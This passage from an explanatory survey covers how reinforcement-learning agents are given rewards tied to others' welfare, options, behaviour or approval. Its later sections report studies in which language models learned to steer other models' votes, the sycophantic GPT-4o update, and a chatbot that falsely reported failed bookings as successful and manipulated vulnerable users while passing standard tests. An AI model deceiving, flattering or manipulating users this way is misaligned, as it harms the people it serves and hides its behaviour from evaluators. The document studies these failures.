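An agent can use the estimate in its training reward or in its policy update. In the training reward, the estimate replaces the others' true rewards in a formula such as inequity aversion. In the policy update, many algorithms compare what followed each action with what the value function had predicted, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. The second method leaves the reward unchanged and adds a similar score for the other agents to the advantage, using the agent's own reward model and value function. For example, if cleaning scores −0.5 for the agent and 0.4 on average for the others, and the others' score has a weight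 of 3, the total is −0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the agent becomes more likely to clean. Strictly speaking, this agent has no social reward, since its reward doesn't change when the others do better. Mohamed and colleagues note that the update doesn't correspond to any fixed objective.

They tested both methods in Cleanup with five agents, Commons Harvest with seven, and a game called Escape Room. In Escape Room, each agent chooses at each step to stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least half the agents pull it at once, the door opens and each agent at the door gets 10 points. With five agents, the best total is 17, when three pull the lever and two go to the door.

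The table gives averages over eight training runs. Benevolent agents add a share of the others' average outcome to their own. The self-referenced benevolent agents use the estimate in the policy update, and the self-referenced inequity-averse agents use it in the reward.

| | Escape Room total | Cleanup total | Cleanup poorest agent | Harvest total | Harvest poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
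| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, self-referenced | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, self-referenced | 17.0 | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

Self-referenced agents cooperated in all three games, and in Cleanup the inequity-averse ones did better than those that saw the true rewards. That advantage probably has little to do with self-reference, because the self-referenced agents in this comparison also had a look-ahead, which doubled their total in Cleanup, and the agents with true rewards didn't. The look-ahead adds the value of the other agent's next position to what that agent has already earned. Without it, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the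 cleaner.

In Commons Harvest, true rewards gave the higher total. Agents that used them earned 657 if they were benevolent and 744 if they had a social value orientation, while the best self-referenced agents earned 416. The researchers suggest that the estimates were weakest in this game. The reward model relied on image features that the network had learned for choosing actions, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by the beam dominated what the reward model learned.

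But most of the extra apples went to one agent, which took about 560 of the 657. The poorest self-referenced agent did better than the poorest agent in that group, though much worse than the poorest selfish agent. Fairness in this game is also weak evidence of concern for others, because the highest result for a poorest agent, 31.2, came from a control group whose agents ignored one another and trained on a rescaled version of their own reward.

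An agent can't recognise a reward in others if it has never received that reward itself. In Escape Room, benevolent agents whose reward included the estimate never escaped unless they also had the look-ahead. Without it, they had never gone through the open door, so their reward models assigned no value to another agent doing so.

Another agent's prospects were harder to estimate than its current reward. When each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself, the estimated rewards still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true ones. Yet inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup, and adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also reduced their total to zero. Each agent's value function had been trained on that agent's own window, and it was inaccurate for positions in parts of the map that the window didn't show. Benevolent agents that used the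 estimate in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples.

Another extension added a record of how every agent had done in past episodes. Without it, the same three agents in Escape Room pull the lever in every episode and lose points for it. With it, an agent that has been ahead gives less weight to its own gains. Inequity-averse groups of five then shared the task of pulling the lever, and the poorest agent gained 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1. The group's total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so exactly three did so only 18 per cent of the time. In a similar test with benevolent agents, replacing the estimates in the record with true returns made little difference.

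### Inferring what another agent wants

An agent can also learn what its partner wants by watching what the partner does. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, someone who walks from one room to another may like the second room or dislike the first.

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent this way alongside a partner that followed a fixed policy. The agent first learns to predict the partner's actions, and treats the scores behind these predictions as the partner's estimated values. It then works out the reward that would make those values consistent:

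reward = value of the action taken − γ × value of the best next action

If both values are 10 and γ is 0.9, the inferred reward is 1. The method expresses these rewards as weights on a list of events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. Since the scale is arbitrary, the method rescales the weights so that their absolute values add up to the same total as the agent's own.

The training reward is s times the agent's own reward plus 1 − s times the partner's inferred reward. The weight s changes with the situation, unlike Bussmann and colleagues' selfishness weight. It rises when an action would leave the partner better off than the agent, and falls when the partner would be worse off. In the video game Pac-Man, where the agent earned 50 points for harming the ghost that chased it, s averaged 0.27 when the agent harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed the agent. With the settings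 used, s should stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so the 0.86 is presumably due to inaccuracy in the model that predicts the next state. The sympathetic agent harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues speculate that always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn.

In two other games, the partner collected pellets, and only the agent could open a door that stood in its way. The agent lost a point by opening it. Sympathetic agents learned to do so, but the rewards they inferred changed with the layout:

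| | Partner eats a pellet | Door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Partner locked in, all its pellets outside | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| One of its pellets behind the door | 3.2 | −2.3 |

The partner wanted pellets in both games, but the reward inferred from the first treated the open door as its main goal rather than a means of getting them. The first game also counted only the moment the door opened, while the second counted every step it stayed open. An agent that had learned from the first layout might keep opening doors for a partner that had no use for them. Inverse reinforcement learning will find a reward for any behaviour, including behaviour that no reward produced. The ghost in Pac-Man followed a fixed rule, yet in the smallest game the method assigned it a reward of −290 for being harmed and −257 for every ordinary step.

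### Translating the other's tastes

In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues combine inference with self-projection. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can't make sense of a friend enjoying liquorice until she imagines that the friend is eating chocolate.

EMOTE estimates how a partner is doing with a second network, which redraws the partner's situation and passes the new picture to a copy of the agent's own value function. The network is trained to change the picture as little as possible while making the agent's best action in it match what the partner actually did. If the partner keeps walking to yellow pellets and the agent collects red ones, the network learns to turn the yellow pellets red. The agent then values the partner's pellets as it values its own. This keeps both agents' rewards on a similar scale and narrows down the many rewards that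 could explain the partner's behaviour. Researchers can also look at the redrawn pictures to check how the network has matched the partner's situation to the agent's.

EMOTE inferred similar rewards for pellets in two games with a door, unlike the earlier sympathetic agent. In the game with one pellet behind the door, two versions of EMOTE opened the door 38 and 40 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the sympathetic agent and 9 per cent for a selfish one. In a game where the agent could gain by harming its partner, the two versions harmed the partner 17 and 24 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the sympathetic agent and 50 per cent for the selfish one. The margins of error were wide, at 10 to 15 percentage points for most of these figures.

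EMOTE assumes that everything one agent values has a counterpart that the other values about as much. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that EMOTE will represent a partner only crudely if the partner's goals are more complicated than the agent's. It may also find no counterpart, for example when the agent collects objects and the partner wants to explore.

### Separating what people want from whom they care about

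Both methods assume that a partner acts only in its own interest, but partners may care about others too. If Anna gives Ben her pear, she may dislike pears, or she may like them and care about Ben. An agent that guesses wrong will either take away food she wants or give her food she doesn't.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate these explanations. They assume that in a group of n agents, each acts on

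Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ

where the sum runs over the others and λᵢ is the agent's altruism level. With two agents, λ is the same as the welfare weight w. The task is to recover both r and λ from behaviour.

Their solution is to watch the same agent in different groups. Suppose a pear is worth 2 to Ben and −1 to Carl. If Anna values it at 1 and has λ = 1, so that she weighs others' rewards as much as her own, she gives it to Ben because his gain of 2 exceeds her loss of 1. She doesn't give it to Carl, who would be worse off. If she is selfish and values the pear at −1, she gives it to either of them. Anna gives Ben the pear in both cases, so we also have to see her with Carl to tell which case is true.

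The example takes Ben's and Carl's tastes as known, but the method has to infer everyone's at once. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that one group isn't enough even if we know every agent's λ, because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. If each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, we can recover its own reward up to a constant. Not knowing λ adds no further ambiguity under the same conditions. Adding one agent to the pool can be enough, and in the best case the method needs only three groups.

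An agent meant to help someone should distinguish what she wants for herself from how she wants others to fare. If it serves everything that seems to motivate a spiteful person, it will help her harm her victims. Villin and Dimitrakakis report that policies meant to be altruistic could turn out hostile when they were based on rewards that mixed the two motives. They tested their method for separating the two on randomly generated games and on a version of the cooking game Overcooked with antisocial chefs, and report that it recovered both rewards and altruism levels accurately.

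Their model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the observed agents already know one another's rewards, so only the observer has to infer them. The second is that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, which rules out the conditional concern described in the previous section and favouritism towards friends and family.

### Coupling one agent's state to another's

A third approach starts from the body. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as energy or temperature, within a range that keeps an organism alive. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, define an agent's drive as the distance between its internal state and the state it needs to be in, and reward it for reducing that drive. They couple two agents by adding half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

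D = D_own + 0.5·D_partner

This amounts to a welfare weight of 0.5 on the partner's recovery.

Their first experiment imitates studies in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, controls the food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to its partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step. The episode ends if either agent goes ten steps with low energy.

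The researchers compared four kinds of agent that held food and could pass it to a partner. The first saw only its own energy level and was driven only by that. The second could also see its partner's level, the third had a drive coupled to its partner's level but couldn't see it, and the fourth had both the coupled drive and the ability to see. The first two rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. The third passed food often, whether or not its partner was hungry. The fourth was the most likely to pass food when its partner was hungry. Seeing a partner's hunger therefore rarely led to help unless that hunger also affected the observer's own drive. The same pattern appeared when the agent had to carry food along a corridor, and when both agents moved freely and could become too weak to walk.

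This result partly follows from how the experiment defines reward. Without coupling, the partner's hunger can't change the possessor's immediate reward. The possessor also gains nothing from a longer episode, because its own energy losses and recoveries cancel out. If it had needed its partner alive, for example to find food the next day, seeing the partner's hunger might have been enough to make it help. A later section covers whether concern can arise from a selfish reward. The experiment does clearly show that the two parts of empathy have different roles, since coupling gave the possessor a reason to help and seeing its partner's state let it recognize when to do so.

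Coupling also doesn't solve the problem of estimating a partner's energy level, since the simulation supplied it. Yoshida and Man suggest that future agents could infer it from emotional behaviour. With some partners, an agent may be able to read the level directly, as with another robot's battery.

### A partner with unusual tastes

Self-projection fails when the partner wants something the agent doesn't. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but doing the same to a cat would be bad for the cat. They also note that people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting.

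Suppose the agent values an apple at 1 and a pear at 0, while its partner values an apple at −1 and a pear at 2. The table shows the values each method would assign to the partner if it otherwise worked perfectly.

| | Partner gets an apple | Partner gets a pear |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's actual reward | −1 | 2 |
| Self-projection | 1 | 0 |
| Inference, rescaled to the agent's own total | −0.33 | 0.67 |
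| EMOTE | 0 | 1 |
| Coupling with a direct reading | −1 | 2 |

The self-projecting agent hands over apples, which its partner dislikes. With a welfare weight of 1, it would give up almost 1 point of its own reward to make its partner 1 point worse off. The sympathetic agent's method of inference gets the ranking right but estimates the partner's feelings at a third of their real size, because the agent's own tastes add up to 1 and the partner's to 3. EMOTE imagines the pear as an apple, but because the agent dislikes neither fruit, it can at best treat the apples its partner dislikes as neutral. Coupling gives the right answer only under the table's assumption that a sensor measures the partner's welfare by the partner's own standards. If the agent judged the partner's state against its own ideal temperature or energy level, it would make the same kind of error as the self-projecting agent.

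Mohamed and colleagues ran only one experiment on differing tastes, and it was much milder. Two of five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Self-reference did no visible harm, and the poorest inequity-averse agent earned 224 with self-referenced estimates and 117 with true rewards. But even the agents that saw the true rewards didn't give more apples to those who valued them more, so the test couldn't show how much harm a wrong estimate does. The test also included no agent that wanted something the others disliked.

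Bussmann and colleagues suggest projecting only some rewards, since physical harm is bad for most agents but tastes in food vary. An agent could avoid knocking others over without assuming that they like apples. This makes projection safer but gives the agent less information about how to help others.

Inference could do better, but it needs more varied evidence than a single partner in a single layout provides. Observing a partner in different layouts helps to separate what it wants from the steps it takes to get it, and observing it with different companions helps to separate its tastes from its concern for others. Even then, choices can't show how strongly a perfectly rational partner feels, because doubling all its rewards would leave every choice the same. The methods that rescale rewards or translate tastes therefore assume that both agents feel about equally strongly.

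Bussmann et al. and Mohamed et al. both suggest that an agent use its own tastes as a first guess at another's, then correct the guess by observation. Suppose an agent that prefers apples to pears is 90 per cent sure that its partner does too, and that anyone picks their favourite fruit nine times out of ten. If the partner picks a pear, the agent's confidence should fall to 50 per cent, and after a second pear to 10 per cent. This works only if the partner has a choice. An agent that keeps handing over apples won't learn that its partner prefers pears unless the partner can object. Bussmann et al. propose a signal that the partner could send whenever something has gone badly for it.

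## Rewards for others' freedom of choice and for influence over them

Every method in the previous section can misjudge what another agent wants. A helper can avoid some of these mistakes by making more outcomes available and leaving the choice to the person it helps. If it opens the door between a woman and the kitchen, she can fetch an apple or a pear or stay where she is, and the helper needn't know which she prefers. Researchers turn this idea into a reward using empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its own future situation. The helper's reward depends on the woman's empowerment rather than its own.

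### Measuring what a person can do

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition:

E(s) = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is a sequence of actions starting in state s, and S is the state where it ends. H(S) is the uncertainty about that final state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. The difference, I(A; S), is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much we learn about the final state from knowing the actions. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to action sequences.

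A woman stands in the second of five cells in a row, with a door between the second and third cells. She makes two moves, each left, right or staying put. She can end up in cell 1 or 2 if the door is closed, and in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4 if it is open. Her moves determine the final cell, so H(S | A) is zero and her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells she can reach. That is 1 bit with the door closed and 2 bits with it open, so a helper whose reward is her empowerment gains 1 point by opening the door.

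Now suppose a machine carries her to one of the four cells at random, whatever she does. She could still end up in any of them, but her actions don't affect which, so her empowerment is zero. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer et al., 2021) uses a simpler measure that depends on the states another agent can reach and not on its actions. By that measure, her score would still be four. In the paper's tests, helpers trained this way did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

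### Helping without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to whatever else the helper's reward contains. In their first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and a helper that couldn't see the person's goal could move the blocks. They compared it with helpers that inferred the goal from the person's movements. With the person in the centre and a block on each side, the results over 100 trials were:

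| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every cell on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring helpers failed when they moved a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, so neither made progress. The empowering helper avoided this failure but took almost twice as many steps as a helper whose two candidate goals included the right one.

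The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Twenty people played with a software copilot that could override their controls. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Adding this measure to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. The copilot couldn't see the landing site, but its reward in both conditions also depended on landing there, so the experiment tests empowerment only as a supplement to a reward for the person's goal. When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot took over and hovered.

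Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum in the definition with the person's actual behaviour. They call the result effective empowerment. Their helper learns to predict later states with and without knowing the person's action, and its reward is

log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)]

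If the woman in the corridor is equally likely to head for each of four cells, knowing her choice raises that cell's probability from 1/4 to 1, and the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. But if she always heads for cell 4, knowing her action adds nothing, and the reward is zero even with the door open. Relying on her actual behavior makes the measure easier to learn from data, but it gives a helper little reason to keep options open for a person with very regular habits.

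Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain minimum reward on average over all the goals she might have, but not for the goal she actually has. The result requires a long enough horizon, and it assumes that the person tends to choose better actions, can reach every state, and has goals spread evenly over the states.

They tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked, with a partner that imitated human play:

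| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens, but neither competing method did clearly better than a helper that acted at random, so outscoring them was not a demanding test.

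### Leaving decisions to the programmer

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that complete code. When a programmer types routine code, her next words are easy to predict and give little information about how the program will turn out. An assistant should write this code for her and stop when she has a decision to make.

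To find the stopping points, the researchers use a language model to estimate the probability of each stretch of an existing program. They then train the assistant to reproduce the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three have a combined probability of about 0.85 and all four have about 0.42, so the assistant learns to stop after the third. Because the assistant learns by imitating selected text rather than by reinforcement learning, it has no social reward in the strict sense.

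In simulations, the method raised the success rate on programming problems by an average of 192 per cent over an assistant fine-tuned on the same programs without this selection. The same language model wrote the training programs and simulated the programmer, which may have made the programmer's decisions unusually easy to predict.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant and a model without this training, and 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the assistant more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other model's. But the other model made more suggestions (about 333 per user against 208), and they were nearly twice as long, so people may simply have preferred an assistant that interrupted less. The study also used a much looser threshold, of about 0.06, so its assistant would often have written past points where the programmer had a real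 choice.

### When a person wants fewer options

Many things people want reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel wherever they like. A helper that maximised the couple's empowerment would have a reason to discourage them from having the child. Similarly, if someone gave their car keys to a friend before going out drinking, a helper that maximised that person's empowerment would have a reason to return the keys.

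Part of the trouble is that empowerment counts states without asking whether anyone would want them, so another broom cupboard adds as much as another hospital. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead. For each goal a person might have, they calculate C, the probability that she would attain it, discounted for delay. Her power is then

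log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. (They allow other exponents above 1 but recommend 2.) Two goals that she can attain for certain give her 1 bit. Four goals that she can each attain half the time give 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits, so the measure favours a few dependable options over many uncertain ones. It can also allow for human mistakes, since C depends on how the person would actually behave if she had that goal.

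Counting goals doesn't help the couple, though. Heitzig and Potham require the measure to treat all goals alike, and their helper forms no beliefs about which goal a person has. They think people's goals change too much, and are too hard to infer from behaviour, for a helper to rely on learning them. But without such beliefs, a helper can't distinguish a person who gives up an option willingly from one who loses it. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, which would let a helper give weight to clear evidence of what someone wants.

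### Bystanders and conflicting options

More options for one person can mean fewer for another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues can't find a place to meet. They trained assistants to maximise one user's effective empowerment on grids that also contained a bystander. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way, and a box it cleared from the user's path might end up in the bystander's.

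Yang and colleagues measure the damage by comparing the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with its empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and giving the assistant more abilities didn't always make things worse. The user and the bystander followed fixed policies, so the bystander couldn't adapt or object.

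Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward would help with blocked paths, but not with every harmful option. For example, a key to a neighbour's house increases a person's empowerment because being able to rob the neighbour is an additional option. The neighbour may lose no options until someone uses the key.

When two people's options conflict, the designer has to choose how to combine them, just as a social planner has to choose a welfare function. Adding up the bits is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of options, so it ranks outcomes as Nash welfare would if each person's reward were her number of options. Heitzig and Potham want stronger protection for people with little power. In the simplest version of their formula, the total for two people is −log₂(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of goals each can attain for certain:

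| Attainable goals | Sum of bits | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 and 2 | 5 | 0.83 |

The second outcome has the larger sum of bits, but the first scores higher under Heitzig and Potham's formula. Under their formula, if one person's goals fall from four to two, no increase in the other person's goals can make up for it. They argue that an AI system with this objective would also follow orders, accept correction and share resources fairly, but they base this on analysis of simplified situations and haven't yet tested it in experiments.

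*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that an agent that maximises empowerment can be egoistic or altruistic, depending on whose empowerment it maximises. Myers and colleagues warn that changing the sign of the reward would produce an agent that minimises a person's options, and that someone could use such an agent against political opponents.

### A reward for changing what others do

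Mutual information can also measure how much an agent affects its partner's behaviour. Jaques and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this a reward. Agent k's training reward is a weighted sum of its own reward and an influence term:

cₖ = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ Σ p(ã)·p(aⱼ | ã) ]

The outer sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution inside the brackets gives the probabilities of j's next action given the action k took. The second averages these probabilities over the actions k might have taken instead, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second.

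Suppose a partner in Cleanup goes to the river with probability 0.9 if the agent steps left and 0.1 if it steps right. The agent steps each way half the time, so the partner's average probability of going is 0.5. When the agent steps left, its influence term is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the partner ignored the agent, the term would be zero.

To calculate this, the training program needs to know how likely each of the partner's responses would be after every action the agent might have taken, so it uses a very detailed model of how the partner responds. But the formula doesn't include how well the partner does. If going to the river made the partner lose 50 points, the agent would still get 0.53 bits for sending it there. The reward therefore passes the test for social rewards only in the weak sense that payments did.

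The influence reward nevertheless improved coordination in Cleanup and Harvest. One influencing agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so others could infer from its movement that food was nearby. A partner that is still learning has a reason to respond to signals like this and to ignore signals that lower its own reward. An agent rewarded for influencing such a partner may therefore have to be useful to it. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) more explicitly directs influence toward the team's goal by adding a reward for affecting other agents' next states to the team's shared reward.

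### Language models that learn to steer votes

A partner that doesn't learn lacks this protection. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play games in which some players have secret roles and everyone argues about who is who. The other players were language models that did not change during training.

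Rewarding a model only when its side won gave unreliable results. In Werewolf, the average reward rose as high as 0.88 during training but finished at about 0.38. A win depends on many messages and on everyone else's votes, so it gives the model little information about which of its own messages helped. Models learned much more consistently when rewarded for working out other players' hidden roles. One model's accuracy at identifying teams in the game Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 per cent.

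The researchers then rewarded models directly for influencing others. In One Night Werewolf, the villagers win if they vote out the hidden Werewolf. The trained model played the Minion, who knows the Werewolf's identity and wins if the Werewolf escapes. It chose an innocent player as its target, and its reward rose when the others voted for that player rather than the Werewolf. All five models tested got better at this, but the share of votes for the chosen target rose by 28.7 per cent for DeepSeek-7B and by only 2.1 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

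Another task measured influence in Avalon by having the other players vote on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model, and vote again. The reward depended on whether the final result was the one the model was supposed to bring about, and on how far the votes had moved towards it. The gains were more even here, between 10.6 and 21.3 per cent. Longer messages don't explain the gains for most of the models, and DeepSeek-7B improved while writing less.

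The Minion's reward conflicts directly with the interests of the players it persuades, because they lose by voting as it wants. The better it understands them, the more it can harm them. The same skill can also help a group. When the researchers trained all the players on one side of a six-player Werewolf game to identify roles and coordinate votes, that side's win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100, although winning was not the main reward.

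The manuscript is unfinished in places, and it describes one of its curves, for DeepSeek-7B's ability to identify teams in Avalon, as a placeholder. Human evaluators judged the trained models' play more persuasive and more socially useful, but the models learned to steer the votes of other language models. Human players might be harder to persuade, and might stop trusting a player who had misled them in an earlier game.

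## Rewards that depend on what others think of the agent

An approval reward is a social reward that depends on how favourably others judge the agent. The language models that learned to steer votes in Werewolf instead earned reward by changing what other players believed about somebody else.

People tend to think well of those who help them, so an approval reward and a welfare weight often favour the same act. They can favour different acts when help goes unnoticed. An agent with a welfare weight gains when its partner finds an apple, whoever left it there, while an agent with an approval reward gains only if its partner thinks better of it. The agent with an approval reward therefore gains as much by taking credit for somebody else's apple as by leaving one itself.

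### When the true answer is unwelcome

They also differ when the truth is disappointing. Suppose a woman needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot whether the cheapest set has it. It doesn't, and the only set that does costs twice as much. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores the outcome of such a conversation at 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her need. If what she buys does meet her need, the score is the lowest price at which she could have met it divided by the price she paid. The ratings below, from 1 to 5, are invented for the example.

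| Chatbot's answer | Her rating straight afterwards | Outcome for her | Her rating once the set arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: only the dearer set has 8K | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| False: the cheapest set has 8K | 5 | −1 | 1 |

A chatbot gets more reward for lying if it is trained on the user's immediate rating, and more for telling the truth if it is trained on her outcome. If its reward is the immediate rating plus w times the outcome, the truth gets 2 + w and the lie gets 5 − w, so the truth gets more reward only when w is above 1.5. The rating she gives later is also an approval reward, but it is higher for the truth than for the lie.

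### Training on human ratings

The most widely used approval reward comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a language model into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, usually by the formula

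P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people prefer A three times out of four, the scores should differ by about 1.1. Finally, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

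Nobody reads most of the answers in the final stage, so the assistant's reward is a prediction of what people would prefer. If the people who made the comparisons were biased toward confident answers, the reward model probably learned that bias too, and the assistant will score higher for sounding confident.

Approval can still be a good guide when the judge is careful. For example, a rater who checks every fact rewards accuracy. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why ratings go wrong. People like answers that support their existing views, and they often rate an answer before its consequences appear. They may not see everything the chatbot did, and a few may reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

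### The GPT-4o update

Developers combine several reward signals. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published guidelines, as well as whether users like them. The balance between these signals matters, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

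The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The shop's chatbot shows how this can happen. With w = 2, telling the truth earns 4 points and lying earns 3, so the chatbot should be honest. If the developer adds 2 points for a thumbs-up, and the woman gives one only for the answer she wanted to hear, lying earns 5 points and telling the truth still earns 4.

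OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. Users' approval is a poor test of whether a model has learned to please them too much, and one of the measures OpenAI uses in such trials is thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training.

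This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes, which included a new way of using the chatbot's memory of past conversations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Learning whom to manipulate

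Williams and colleagues studied the effect of user ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising.

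Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. On political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

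Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers also ran versions in which only some users did. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else.

The majority's preference for good advice protects the minority who like harmful advice only as long as the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart. Suppose there are 10,000 users, 200 of whom prefer harmful advice, and each gives +1 for the kind of reply they like and −1 for the other kind. Giving everyone good advice earns 9,800 − 200 = 9,600, and giving everyone harmful advice earns −9,600. But a chatbot that can distinguish the groups earns 10,000 by giving harmful advice to the 200 who like it and good advice to everyone else.

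The simulation made this fairly easy. The researchers had a language model write background information implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users may give fewer clues. The raters were also simulated, and Williams and colleagues say the simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. They argue that the results still matter if a small fraction of people give such ratings.

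Adding ordinary safety training throughout reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training, and some of those with added safety training scored better. A test that gives every user the same bland background could miss a chatbot that manipulates one person in fifty. Small differences in such scores are therefore hard to interpret, such as the rise from 0.685 to 0.700 (lower is better) on one sycophancy test after Liang and colleagues used RLHF to train a model on shopping conversations.

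### Rating an answer after its consequences

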